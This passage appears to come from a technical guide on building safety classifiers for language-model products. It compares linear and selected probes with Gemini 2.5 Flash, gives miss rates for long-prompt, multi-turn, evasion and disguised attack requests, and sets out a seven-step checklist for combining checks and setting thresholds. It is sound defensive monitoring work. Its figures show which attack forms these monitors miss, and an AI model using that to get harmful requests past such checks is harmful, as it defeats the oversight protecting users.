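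| Error | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses: short attack requests | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Misses: requests inside very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Misses: requests spread over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Misses: known methods of evasion | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Misses: requests disguised by another model | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
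| False alarms: ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms: harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |

Averaging made the linear probe almost useless on long prompts, where a short request contributes little to the average. The probe might have done better with a different training set-up, because Kramár and colleagues found on other data that theirs suited larger probes better. Still, a boundary fitted to short comments may not work in long conversations.

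The selected probe did better than Flash on long prompts and known methods of evasion, but worse on conversations and disguised requests. This suggests that they could complement each other, although the averages don't show whether they missed the same prompts.

Kramár and colleagues combined the probe with Flash using two thresholds. The program accepts prompts with low probe scores, rejects those with high scores and sends the rest to Flash. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower weighted error than using either classifier alone, though the margins of error were wide. They also report that such a combination can beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. If the prompts sent to Flash were of average length, running Flash on 8% of all prompts would cost about a twelfth as much as running it on all of them, so the two figures may refer to different settings.

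Probes on open models have done well without a second stage, but results vary with the data. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) tested probes on the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The probes had less than 0.2% as many parameters as the model, and their F1 scores were 99% on WildJailbreak, 83% on BeaverTails and 84% on AEGIS 2.0, three sets of harmful and harmless text. This variation is a reason to test a probe on the product's own traffic.

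Adding an instruction to classify the text can make a probe more accurate. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) found that even an instruction to choose between A and B, with no stated criterion, made malicious inputs easier to separate from harmless ones. Naming the criterion helped further when the probe had to keep false alarms very low. But the generator has to process the extra words. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues reported that such a probe used about 3% as much compute as the generator. In their tests, it did about as well as a probe that took a running average of scores and used only 0.1%.

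### Choosing an arrangement

A developer can choose between these arrangements in the following order.

1. Check what access the generator allows. SASA and probes need its internal representations, which usually requires the weights. Self-debiasing needs only next-word probabilities. If an interface returns nothing but text, the options are a separate scorer or the model's stated verdict.

2. Collect labelled examples from the product's traffic in every language it serves. Even self-debiasing, which needs no labels to steer, needs them for testing. A few thousand examples may be enough to train a probe, as they were for Gemini, but SASA's accuracy kept improving up to about 500,000 comments.

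3. Test the model's own signal on those examples before adding anything. Small models and languages with little training text are the likeliest weak points. Where the signal does poorly, use a separate scorer trained on suitable labels, if they exist. Where it does well, measure its overlap with a separate scorer before paying for both.

4. Match the second check to the harm. A word filter suits a short list of words that are never acceptable in the product. If the meaning depends on earlier turns, the second check has to read the conversation. Anthropic's high-risk failure rate halved when one classifier read prompts and replies together. For polite but dangerous advice, at least one check needs labels for that harm, because a second toxicity scorer would probably miss the same answers.

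5. Decide how long users can wait. A probe's score is available while the model writes, but a separate scorer takes at least one more run. In a two-stage check, only doubtful drafts wait for it. If the product shows words as the model generates them, it must either pause on doubtful passages or accept that users may see some harmful text before the program stops.

6. Choose the thresholds according to the cost of a miss. For occasional rudeness, the model's own signal and regular audits may be enough. A second check on doubtful drafts makes sense when preventing one miss is worth more than the scorer runs needed to catch it, 69 or 125 in the invented example, plus any extra false alarms. If a single miss could cause serious harm, run both checks on everything. Developers also vary the threshold by model: Anthropic set a larger safety margin for the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 than for those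 on its other models.

7. Keep testing after launch. Send a random sample of accepted drafts to the second check and to human reviewers, since this is the only way to find harmful drafts that the first check confidently passed. A scorer that helps to block drafts can't also be the independent grader. The developer should also confirm that all traffic reaches the checks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a gap of eleven months, ending in April 2026, in which Anthropic's classifiers did not run on those chats.
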